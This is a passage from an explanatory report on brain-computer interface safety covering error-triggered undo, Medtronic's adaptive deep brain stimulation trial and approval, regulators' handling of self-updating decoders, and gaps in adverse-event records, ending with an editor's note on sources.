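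In a separate test with simulated noise, the safety rate was 36.5% for clean signals, which is hard to reconcile with the 94% to 97% in the main test. The rate for noisy signals was 98.1%, but a high score is easy to get there because stopping commands is usually right when the signal is very noisy.

All the decoders were fixed, and nobody controlled a robot live. Self-training can make an adaptive decoder more confident while it gets worse, and the confidence thresholds would then let more wrong commands through. Checks that don't use the decoder's confidence, such as whether the robot can reach the object, would still work.

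### When does automatic undo help?

Software can also carry out a command, then reverse it if the user's brain reacts as though something went wrong. *When a brain interface should undo a command* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) describes a test of this that Weger and colleagues published in November 2026. Ten people who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epilepsy made grasping movements to change lanes in a simple racing game, and the researchers looked for brain activity that followed unwanted lane changes.

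The signal was clearest in the anterior insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, where a classifier reached a peak accuracy of 93% on stored data. The study's preprint, *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, describes activity that began there and spread to the prefrontal cortex.

Two of the ten then played with automatic correction. A classifier examined the first second after each lane change, and if it detected an error, the game moved the car back. The researchers set it to avoid false alarms, and it caught about 75% of the wrong lane changes and reversed about 5% of the correct ones. Results improved across the two players' pooled games, but one player benefited more than the other.

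The game suited this method because players had three to four seconds to react to an obstacle, so a correction after one second was still useful. The researchers left out commands that the system had missed, because they couldn't tell exactly when those should have happened. The participants could move their hands, unlike most people who need a BCI.

Whether undo helps depends on how often the decoder is wrong to begin with. Let p be the share of commands that are wrong, s the share of wrong commands that the detector catches, and f the share of correct commands it reverses by mistake. If every command is either right or wrong, and reversing it turns one into the other, the share of errors left is

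p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f

The first part is the errors the detector misses, and the second is the correct commands it spoils. The table uses a detector with s = 80% and f = 5%.

| Errors before undo | Errors missed | Correct commands spoiled | Errors after undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 1% | 4.75% | 5.75% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 4.95% | 5.15% |

The same detector more than halves the errors of a poor decoder but makes those of a very good one five times as common. Undoing the outputs it flags reduces errors only if the decoder's error rate p is greater than f/(s + f), where s is the fraction of errors the detector catches and f is the fraction of correct outputs it wrongly flags. Here that threshold is 5.9%.

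A good update may lower an adaptive decoder's error rate below 5.9%, where the undo function starts to do harm. A month of drift may raise the rate above 5.9% and make undo useful again. But the brain signals that the detector uses can also drift. If the detector came to catch only 50% of errors and reverse 20% of correct commands, a decoder with a 20% error rate would end up with a 26% error rate.

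The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrong command instead does ten times as much harm as a needless reversal, undo is worthwhile whenever more than about 0.6% of commands are wrong. False alarms also do less harm if the software only slows the cursor, as in Gontier and colleagues' work, because this delays the user slightly without undoing the movement.

Speech decoders may be able to undo an error if they correct it before the voice speaks. *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2025) reports error signals in the same area that speech BCIs already record from, so detecting a wrong word on the screen might not need extra electrodes. After a message has been sent or an arm has knocked something over, detecting the error can only prevent the next one.

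### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

In adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS), a change in a brain signal changes a person's treatment. Conventional DBS sends pulses of constant strength into a region deep in the brain to reduce symptoms of Parkinson's disease such as slowness, stiffness and tremor. Medtronic's adaptive version measures rhythmic activity between 8 and 30 Hz around the electrodes and adjusts the strength of the pulses in response.

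Medtronic (2025) announced European approval in January 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the feature on 20 February. The company's newer implants already had the feature, but it was switched off. Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson’s aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals* reports that more than 40,000 people have implants in which it could now be enabled wirelessly.

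The device adjusts the stimulation but doesn't retrain itself. A clinician sets the rule it follows. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) describes two modes. In single-threshold mode, stimulation rises when the signal is above one level and falls when it is below. In dual-threshold mode, stimulation rises when the signal is above an upper level, falls when it is below a lower one and stays constant in between. In both modes, the clinician sets a minimum and maximum stimulation strength.

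These limits matter most if the signal drifts. Suppose the recorded rhythm slowly gets stronger for a reason unrelated to the patient's symptoms, such as a change where the electrode meets the tissue. Eventually it stays above the upper threshold all day, and the stimulation rises to its maximum and stays there. In the trial, the average limits in dual-threshold mode were 2.1 and 3.0 milliamps. The energy delivered rises with the square of the current, so the higher level delivers about twice as much. The patient may get side effects, but the stimulation can't go beyond the range the clinician judged safe for them.

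The device also limits how quickly stimulation can change. In dual-threshold mode, the typical setting was two and a half minutes to ramp up and five minutes to ramp down. In single-threshold mode, it was a quarter of a second in each direction.

A patient who feels unwell can pause the adaptation with a handheld controller. The stimulation then goes back to a fixed level that the clinician has programmed. This is much better than stopping the stimulation, because the symptoms could return.

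The device can also respond to the wrong feature. If a patient has two implanted stimulators, one may detect the other's pulses and adjust the treatment based on those instead of brain activity. The trial excluded such patients, and the label tells clinicians not to use the adaptive mode in them.

The trial enrolled 85 people who were already doing well on constant stimulation. Twelve failed the first screening for a usable brain signal, and 60 reached the main comparison, in which they used one or both adaptive modes, each for a month. Participants kept diaries of their "good" hours, when their symptoms were under control without troublesome involuntary movements. A participant counted as a success if they lost no more than two good hours a day compared with constant stimulation. The table covers the larger of the trial's two groups.

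| Result | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main analysis | 35 | 40 |
| Successes | 78.9% | 91.0% |
| Successes, including people who found the mode unacceptable during set-up | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Average change in good hours per day | +0.6 | +1.3 |

This is a low bar, since someone who lost an hour and a half every day would count as a success. The researchers also changed the definition after the trial, because the FDA found the original one made a false positive too likely. Everyone knew when they were on adaptive stimulation, which may have influenced their diary entries. Still, 44 of the 45 people in this group who completed the comparison chose to stay on an adaptive mode afterwards.

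Finding the right settings was the hardest part. Four people had side effects from stimulation during the first phase, on constant settings that had suited them for some time. During the set-up of the adaptive modes, which lasted up to two months, 39 people (56%) had side effects. The share fell to 28% in the main comparison. Most side effects went away after a change of settings or a pause. In keeping with this experience, the FDA's conditions are that clinicians should choose patients carefully, see them regularly during at least the first two months, and offer prompt extra appointments.

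*Neurotech has a timing problem* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) describes two smaller studies from June 2026 that used more personal signals to help people with Parkinson's walk. Scafa and colleagues adjusted stimulation strength to suit different activities in four people. Medication and stimulation both altered the brain signals used to set the strength, so the treatment affected its own input. Louie and colleagues timed the stimulation to the swing of the leg, and three people compared this with their usual treatment at home. Some settings caused brief side effects, which ended when the researchers restored the clinical settings. Finding good settings took an average of 6.4 visits of about five hours each.

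### What have regulators approved?

Adaptive DBS was comparatively easy to assess because its rule stays the same. Medtronic could test one version of the software, and the FDA could approve it. The company also had to show that it had dealt with the risk that electrical interference would hide the brain signal.

Regulators have much less experience with implanted BCIs that decode movement or speech. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces* (2026) reports that only a few invasive BCI products have FDA or European approval, all for limited uses, and that fewer than 100 people worldwide have long-lasting implanted probes. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026) counts the 2025 clearance of Precision Neuroscience's cortical interface as a milestone, but that clearance concerns the hardware on the brain's surface and provides little evidence about whether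 a decoder can safely retrain itself at home for years.

The FDA's guidance on implanted BCIs that restore movement or sensation covers laboratory testing and the design of clinical studies, according to Xing, Zhang and Tu in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (2026). The international standard ISO 14155 sets out good practice for clinical studies of medical devices. Neither gives a tested procedure for responding when a BCI's signal changes during use, including who should investigate and when to suspend or restart the decoder. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (2026) recommends that trials define in advance how they will measure signal stability, along with infections, repeat operations and replacements.

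The FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future software changes and the tests they must pass. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

Such a plan fits best when a company releases a new version a few times a year. Its engineers test that version on a large set of data with known answers, then send it to every user. T15's decoder changes far more often. He confirmed about 121,000 sentences as correct in 19 months, so one round of updates for every six sentences would mean about 20,000 rounds. Each round produces a decoder that only he uses, and the software has to test it on a handful of his sentences with no engineer present.

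A plan could still work if the regulator approved the updating procedure instead of each decoder. The plan would have to specify which weights can change and by how much, which data count as trusted, what test a new version must pass, and what happens if it fails. The manufacturer could then test the whole procedure by simulating months of use with sudden drift, wrong labels and failing electrodes.

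The difficulty is proving the procedure works for people whose signals drift in unfamiliar ways. The evidence for continuous updating at home comes mainly from T15, whose signals were unusually steady. A procedure that passed 20,000 rounds in someone with such steady signals might fail within a week in someone like T5. Regulators might therefore start with tight limits on how far a decoder can move from its last prompted calibration, and loosen them as more people use the system.

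### What do safety records leave out?

Regulators can learn from experience only if someone records it. Xing, Zhang and Tu reviewed the clinical safety evidence for implanted BCIs up to August 2026 and found that it covers surgery much better than everyday use. An earlier survey of 112 studies of BCIs for movement found that only 17.9% had assessed clinical outcomes.

The best record comes from BrainGate. Its first 14 participants had 342 adverse events over 12,203 days, and the investigators attributed 68 of them to the device. Of those 68, six were serious and about half were skin problems, mostly irritation around the connector on the head. No infection inside the skull required treatment in hospital, intravenous antibiotics or removal of the device.

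These figures are reassuring about the implant, but to tell whether an update was dangerous, researchers would also need to know how many hours each person used the decoder and which version was running at the time. Suppose one version runs for 290 days and causes five unwanted wheelchair movements, and its replacement causes another five in ten days. The combined rate is one event a month, even though the rate rose from one every 58 days with the old version to one every two days with the new one.

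Xing, Zhang and Tu propose recording the start date, end date and hours of use for every version of the hardware and software. If a decoder updates several times an hour, its software would have to record this automatically, and it should also save the data each version learned from. The proposed record also includes how much the person relies on the BCI, whether they have a tested fallback, and how their use of the device ended. Nobody has tested whether clinics can collect all this, or whether doing so would make users safer.

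Voluntary reports can't establish how often device problems occur. The FDA's public database of these problems can reveal a recurring fault, but it doesn't show how many people used the device without trouble.

The case of a woman in Utrecht shows why a safety record should include loss of control. She used a fully implanted BCI at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Her use declined after about the sixth year. She stopped a year and a half later because control had become unreliable, although nobody found a technical fault. A record limited to infections, seizures and broken parts would have left out her loss of control. Xing, Zhang and Tu argue that losing a function someone relies on is a safety problem if it risks real harm or leaves them with no effective alternative.

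<!-- Note to the editor: the brief asked for the regulatory material to come from official pages. Only the FDA's summary for adaptive DBS was available. The FDA's BCI guidance and ISO 14155 rest on S3, and the short description of predetermined change control plans rests on general knowledge and needs checking against the FDA's guidance. ISO 14971, the EU medical device rules and the EU AI Act are left out for lack of a page, and the list of approvals as of late 2026 rests on reviews (S13, S14). The account of Weger et al. rests on S5 and the preprint abstract (S6), not the journal text. -->
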